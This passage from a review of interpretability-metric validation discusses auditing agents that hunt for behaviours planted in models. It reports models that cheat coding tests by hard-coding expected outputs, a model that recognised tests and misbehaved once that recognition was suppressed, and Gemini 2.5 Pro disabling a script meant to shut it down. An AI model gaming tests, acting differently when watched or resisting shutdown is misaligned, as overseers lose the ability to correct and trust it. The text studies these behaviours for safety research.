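| Three tools that write many prompts automatically | 51.6% to 58.0% |
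| The same three techniques with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read model internals. Their advantage probably comes partly from volume, since one request can return answers to 100 prompts, while a chat message returns only one answer. Tool outputs also don't count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. A limit on the total number of model calls might therefore produce a different ranking.

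The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool's method suits the format of the training documents, so its high scores on those models may be due as much to how they planted the behaviours as to the tool itself.

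Averages can also hide opposite effects on different behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with the Petri summaries, the agent discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users, but it did so in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone. The summaries made it worse at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 of 64 runs with them and 60 of 64 with chat alone. Someone choosing a tool would need to know which kind of fault to expect.

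### When interpretability tools helped

The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The table shows the average change for the five tools compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
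| Conversations | Good examples only | About 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Across all four groups, the gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the harm, lowering success by 13.2 points on its own, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average. The activation oracle and the second kind of steering did best, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool that made no difference would beat chat alone on about seven by chance, so the size of the gains is better evidence for these tools than the number of behaviours.

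The group that benefited was also the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across configurations. The hardest group, trained on conversations and with KTO, averaged 22.2%. In that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which an SAE clearly helped. A model trained on documents, with good examples only, expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the SAE listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the tools that write prompts automatically.

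If the SAE made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would occur less than 2% of the time. However, this is one of 672 pairings of a tool with a model, so some gaps that large would probably appear by chance. The model is also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. Six of the 14 models in the group that benefited most were among those 12, so the 6.7-point gain may be somewhat larger than the tools would produce on new behaviours.

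### Standalone scores and the tool-to-agent gap

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed two cheaper tests of the tools as proxy metrics for the target measure, the agent's success.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received all of a tool's outputs for a model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, knew the hidden behaviour and judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. A tool passed on a model if at least 10% of its outputs were strong evidence, and its score was the share of models on which it passed.

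Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. They chart the scores and explain the gap with examples, but they don't report a correlation between the standalone scores and the agent's success. The results therefore show that standalone scores can mislead, but not how often relying on them would lead to choosing the wrong tool. They suggest three causes for the gap.

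**The agent might not use the tool.** In two thirds of the runs where the agent had one of the simpler black-box tools, it never used the tool. The version that writes its own prompts reliably revealed certain behaviours, but the agent found them in only about 15% of runs with the simpler version.

**A noisy tool can distract the agent.** Under honesty steering, models often confessed to bad behaviour they did not have. The agent then followed these false leads instead of continuing a productive investigation. Even among the models that were easiest to audit, this lowered the success rate by 11 points.

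**The agent may not work out what the evidence means.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

The second standalone test can't detect this last problem, because the judge already knows the answer. A feature for programming formats looks like a strong clue to someone who knows that the model cheats on tests, but it fits many other behaviours too.

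Two differences between the tests could also contribute to the gap. In the standalone tests, the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle analysed the model's response to a single question, "What is your goal?", but the agent received their results from 50 prompts. The standalone scores are therefore for a somewhat different tool from the one the agent used. The standalone tests also measure everything a tool reveals, while the agent's results measure what the tool adds to chat. A tool that gave clear evidence of flattery, emotional manipulation and self-promotion would score well on its own but add almost nothing for the agent, which already finds all three reliably by chatting.

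### How much depends on the agent

The best tools did far better than simpler versions of the same techniques. Both gave the agent the same kind of access to the model, and the difference came from who wrote the prompts. A low success rate can therefore mean that a tool provides little information or that this agent used it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better agent would also find more behaviours by chatting with the model, which would leave less for any tool to add.

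The scoring rule also counted the agent as successful if one of its ten guesses was right, with no direct penalty for nine false accusations. The agent may also guess common faults such as flattery by luck. Running the agent on a model with no planted behaviour would show how often this happens. Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models in their test, so they could count false accusations as well as successes.

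### Side effects of planting a behaviour

Training a model to show one behaviour can change it in other ways, and an investigator may notice these changes or be misled by them. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of their KTO training pairs mistakenly taught the models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. The fault appeared in 20% of the agent's transcripts they checked, almost all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

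The side effects of planting a behaviour can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that damage to a model's general abilities can make the logit lens less useful.

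Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026), which covers three harmless planted habits and up to seven ways of training each one. The logit lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). In a separate set of 80 models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, they repeated the training with a less damaging method and then tested nine tools. Changes in the models' general quality explained about a quarter of the variation in how much better or worse the logit lens did.

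These correlations show that two researchers could plant the same behaviour and reach different conclusions about the same tool. They don't prove that the damage itself hides the behaviour, because training methods differ in other ways too. Checking how often a model shows the behaviour would not reveal the damage. In one pair of models, both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation.

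The test setup can also reveal a planted flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers added flaws inside the tool that the language model GPT-6 Astra uses to query each clinical model, and GPT-6 Astra tries to find them. An error message could have exposed the code for a flaw, so the researchers removed file paths and other internal details from these messages. Before the audits, they checked that all 32 flawed models answered in the same form as the sound versions.

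### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unexpected behaviours found by running ordinary models on large numbers of prompts, most of them from real users. For example, when asked to explain some code, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

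Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions with known answers. An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

The agent had an activation oracle, an SAE or a tool that describes the model's activity in ordinary language. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved on reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for both models studied and for agents from three companies, even after another AI model, Claude Fable 5, had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used each tool.

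The tools changed the agent's answers, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. They usually detected both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely connected the two. The descriptions written by one tool explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against using the current tools to predict the effects of edits. It is weaker evidence that they can't help people discover natural faults, because Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the type of behaviour. In an auditing game, a tool can help just by pointing to a suspicious topic, as the SAE did with AI regulation. In their study, the question already named the behaviour and a possible cause, so the agent had to work out whether that cause led to the behaviour. Giving the same agent the same kind of question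 about planted behaviours would show which change mattered.

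## What the cases share and how to design a validation study

The main comparisons between an interpretability metric and a target measure produced very different results.

| Study | Proxy metric | Target measure | Unit of analysis | Number | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Overlap with human annotations | Accuracy of human-AI teams | Photograph | 150 per dataset | Pearson −0.12 to 0.22 |
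| Colin and colleagues | Deletion | People's success at predicting a classifier | Attribution method | 6 per scenario | Weak, possibly negative |
| Schuff and colleagues | Joint F1 | Ratings of explanations | Question-answering system | 10 | Tau 0.07 to 0.60 |
| *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* | Accuracy of a trained agent | People's accuracy with the same explanations | Explanation setting | 4 per new task | Same best explanations in both new tasks |
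| Zimmermann and colleagues | Score of a simulated participant | People's accuracy on the same test | Network unit | 767 | Pearson 0.80 |
| Hase and colleagues | Tracing effect | Success of an edit | Fact | 652 | Pearson −0.13 at the default layer |
| Wang and colleagues | Description score | Steering score | SAE | 90 | Tau 0.30 |
| Chanin | Sparse probing on single features | Recovery of known feature directions | SAE | 35 | Spearman 0.49 to 0.76 |
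| Sheshadri and colleagues | Standalone tests of a tool | An agent's success at finding planted behaviours | Tool | At most 12 | No correlation reported |

People supplied the target measure in the first five rows. In the editing and steering studies, researchers changed the model and scored the result automatically. The studies in the last two rows used features known in advance and an AI agent.

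Each method needs its own group of participants, so studies with people can rarely compare many methods. When people worked with whole methods or systems, each comparison had ten data points or fewer. The larger human studies scored single photographs or network units, so they provide little evidence for choosing between methods. The evidence is therefore weakest on what matters most to someone picking a tool for people to use.

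### Where metrics predicted their targets

The two clearest successes came from metrics that imitate the target measure by having a simulated participant or trained agents take a version of the human test. The steering results also fit this pattern. The output score is a small trial of steering, and it led to much better features than the description score did.

The less successful metrics depend on more assumptions. Deletion predicts how well people learn from a heatmap only if removing pixels reveals what the classifier relies on, people can see this in the heatmap, and they can turn it into a rule for new photographs. The correlation weakens if any of these assumptions fails.

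A metric that imitates its target may work only for that target. An agent trained to answer questions about furniture prices can't show which explanation reveals faulty data, so each use needs a new agent. A metric can also imitate a test that is too easy or artificial.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) tested trained agents on a more realistic use of explanations, helping people detect fraud. The agents' results generally agreed with an earlier user study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, which had found no significant difference between three explanation methods. This is weak support for the agents, because the two experiments would also agree if both were too small to detect a difference.

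### How many methods a study needs

To test whether a Pearson correlation r across n methods differs from zero, researchers calculate

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compare it with the critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom. Solving for r gives the smallest correlation that counts as significant:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2).

With six methods, the critical value of t at the 5% level is 2.776, so r must exceed 2.776 / √(7.71 + 4), or about 0.81. The table shows how quickly this threshold falls as a study adds methods.

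| Number of methods | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 0.21 |

A good metric can easily fall short of statistical significance in a small study. If the true correlation is 0.8, a study of six methods will find a significant result only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, a study needs about 10 methods if the correlation is 0.8, 29 if it is 0.5 and 85 if it is 0.3.

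The calculation assumes independent data points, which are easy to overcount. Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, but each SAE appears in 89 of them, so the pairs provide far less information than 4,005 independent comparisons would. The SAEs also cover only three language models and five designs. Training many versions of a few designs is a practical way to enlarge a study, but the results may not carry over to a new design.

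### How noise shrinks a correlation

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the items. If researchers measured everything twice, independently, it would equal the correlation between the two sets of scores. Noise in either the metric or the target lowers the correlation that a study can expect to find:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of target).

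Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and the target has a reliability of 0.5. The expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.45, or about 0.54. A study of six methods would get a significant result only about one time in five, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 25 methods.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation without noise. But anyone using the metric will have only its noisy scores, so the more relevant estimate corrects only for noise in the target. In the example, that estimate is 0.54/√0.5, or about 0.76.

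Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. When Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly, the description score had a standard deviation of 0.004. Among SAEs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.012, the score's reliability would be 0.012² / (0.012² + 0.004²) = 0.90. Among more similar SAEs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.004, it would be only 0.50. This may partly explain why the metrics Chanin tested broadly agreed about very different SAEs but hardly agreed about similar ones.

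### Which negative results hold up

The causal tracing result is the most secure. It rests on hundreds of facts and several editing methods, and tracing predicted little even for the scores that varied a lot.

The Deletion result is inconclusive because each scenario has only six methods and the human scores are noisy. More participants would reduce the noise but would not lower the 0.81 threshold.

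The overlap study had enough photographs, but only about two people judged each one with each heatmap. If the photographs differ as much as assumed earlier, the average of two answers has a reliability of about 0.37, and reaching 0.80 would take about 14 people per photograph. The larger problem is that the heatmaps barely changed people's accuracy, which adding more people would not fix.

The positive relationship in the steering study may be stronger than it looks. Nobody has measured the reliability of the study's scores, but if it is 0.9 for descriptions and 0.5 for steering, and both scores are normally distributed, removing the noise would raise tau from 0.30 to about 0.47. The description score would then order about 73% of pairs correctly instead of 65%, which would still be a poor basis for choosing between two similar SAEs.

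### A procedure for validating a metric

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed that researchers and users work together to define a problem, select methods that might help and test whether they do. Validating a metric takes a few more steps:

1. Name the use. "Debugging" is too broad. Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who worries that a model detects tennis rackets by looking for people. They treat this as a different problem from one involving objects that rarely appear together, so a metric that works for one may fail for the other.
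2. Choose a target measure that would count as success for that use. Run a small pilot with and without explanations. If the explanations make no difference, change the task, because a metric can't predict differences that don't exist.
3. Assemble at least 20 varied methods if possible, including trivial ones such as a random heatmap and an edge detector. Also test the simplest alternative to interpretability, such as showing users the model's confidence. If that works as well, nobody needs the metric for this use.
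4. Measure the noise in both scores. Rerun the metric with new random seeds, and check whether two halves of the participants rank the methods similarly. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full group is 2r / (1 + r).
5. Fix the unit of analysis before looking at the results. Use whole methods if the metric will help people choose a method, and single explanations if it will tell them which explanations to trust.
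6. Report pairwise accuracy with an interval, both with and without the trivial methods.
7. Repeat the test on a second task. A method's usefulness can change completely between tasks, as it did for huskies and leaves.
8. Test the metric again once developers start to optimise for it, as translation researchers learned to do.

More test material can greatly reduce the noise in a metric. With one feature, the standard deviation between Chanin's runs was 0.009 for the standard version of sparse probing and 0.001 for the sae-probes version, which uses many more datasets and also fits its probes more carefully.

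An approximate 95% interval for Kendall's tau is

tanh(atanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √(0.437 / (n − 4))),

where n is the number of methods. Adding 1 to each end and dividing by 2 converts the interval to pairwise accuracy. For Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs, the formula gives a tau of 0.17 to 0.42, almost the same as the interval they calculated by resampling. With few methods or extreme outliers, resampling whole methods is safer.

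### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifiers rely on irrelevant text tags in the images. It would like to use Deletion to choose among many kinds of heatmap.

The hospital's researchers train 50 classifiers, half of which rely on a tag. Auditors use heatmaps to decide which classifiers are faulty. The target measure is the number of correct decisions out of 50, so false alarms count against a method as much as missed faults do. In a pilot, auditors get 26 right without heatmaps and 33 with a popular heatmap method, a difference that a metric could predict.

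The main study covers 18 real attribution methods, a random heatmap and an edge detector, with 10 auditors for each. The researchers then repeat it with a different fault, in which classifiers rely on the type of scanner.

| Comparison | Pairs in the right order | Pairwise accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tags, all 20 methods | 133 of 190 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Text tags, 18 real methods | 96 of 153 | 63% | 46% to 77% |
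| Scanner type, 18 real methods | 92 of 153 | 60% | 43% to 75% |

Deletion's accuracy in the top row looks encouraging partly because it gets all 37 pairs that include a trivial heatmap right. Among the real methods, its accuracy is consistent with chance in both tasks. Treating the 190 pairs as independent would have given an interval of about 63% to 77% in the top row, which is far too narrow.

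They next check whether noise could be hiding a stronger correlation. For text tags, the Pearson correlation among the real methods is 0.39, below the 0.47 needed for significance with 18 methods. The two halves of the auditors correlate at 0.40, so the full group's reliability is 0.80/1.40, or 0.57. Correcting for the auditors' noise raises the correlation to 0.39/√0.57, or about 0.52, so Deletion may be moderately useful.

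Doubling the number of auditors would raise the reliability to 0.73 and the expected correlation to about 0.44, still below 0.47. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the researchers would need about 40 methods as well as the extra auditors.

Auditors get 32 decisions right with the real method that scores best on the Deletion metric, 30 with an average real method and 36 with the one that helps them most. Choosing by Deletion therefore gives the hospital two more correct decisions than choosing at random, but four fewer than using the most helpful method. The hospital can reasonably use Deletion to discard very poor heatmaps, then test the remaining methods with auditors.

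A year later, a company offers a heatmap method trained to maximise the Deletion score. It easily ranks first on the metric, but auditors using it get only 28 decisions right. Without a new test, the hospital would have switched to a method that is worse than average.

### Whether usefulness is the right standard

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to validate automatic metrics as proxies for people's performance on specific tasks. They would count a property such as stability or sparsity in an explanation's favour only if experiments showed that it mattered for the task. Validated metrics would reduce the need for user studies but not replace them.

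They argue that explainability otherwise has no clear sign of progress, so they expect more new methods to add to the confusion. Deep learning, by contrast, could advance before anyone had a good theory of it because researchers could see predictions improving on shared tests. Their survey suggests that users also lack guidance: 52.9% had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

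A team at Google DeepMind made a related case in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to work that researchers can test on today's models. The team judges methods directly by their success on "proxy tasks", so called because they stand in for the larger goal of making future AI systems safe. Despite the name, these tasks are closer to target measures than to proxy metrics.

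In the post's main example, the AI company Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave 0% of the time but had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction could also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, though this is unlikely according to the post. SAEs did no better than this simple form of steering.

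The team's own experience with SAEs supports its argument. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with few active features. The team now thinks it learned little from this work, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks, as in the probing experiments by Smith and colleagues. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge, but they were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models.

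Judging interpretability methods by how well they work on tasks also shows when simple methods are enough. The team investigated why the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

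One objection is that researchers often can't predict which discoveries will be useful. A reader commenting on the post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its later applications. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples from AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time, and the discovery of induction heads, a type of attention head, later led to better designs for another kind of language model. These examples show that understanding can be useful, but they don't show how often it is, because they include only successes.

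Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares this to using a debugger to see what a program does at each step, instead of guessing from its printed output. Future AI systems may also differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail than someone who knows only that it succeeds on a current task.

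Gao still supports measurement. One proposed test replaces a model's real internal activity with activity predicted from the explanations, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another removes everything outside the circuit that supposedly explains a behaviour. According to Gao, researchers have to start with weaker tests because every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest ones they can devise.

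Gao's main evidence of progress is that OpenAI researchers can now explain some behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A 2022 explanation of a behaviour of roughly similar complexity needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. But the newer work trained models specifically to be easier to interpret, so the two results are not directly comparable. A commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate an explanation.

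In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that usefulness will crowd out understanding even if researchers intend to pursue both. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than using simpler methods that ignore them, yet reviewers will compare the two. Research that reveals something true about a model but doesn't beat the simpler methods may lose support. Yogesh would prefer each project to commit to either usefulness or understanding.

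The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims at scientific understanding, and the Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science. The team asks those researchers to check their progress regularly, and counts a correct prediction about a model as a valid test even if the prediction has no practical use. It also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy task. For example, a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie.

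The sides disagree more about how to divide effort between practical tasks and basic understanding. The case for practical tasks is stronger the sooner dangerous AI systems arrive and the more they resemble current ones. Studies of how well metrics predict usefulness can't settle this disagreement.

Researchers who promise better debugging or steering need evidence that their metric predicts success at those tasks. Researchers who aim only at understanding can use a different target measure, such as how often their explanations correctly predict the results of new experiments on the model. Newton's mechanics correctly predicted new observations long before engineers found most of its uses.
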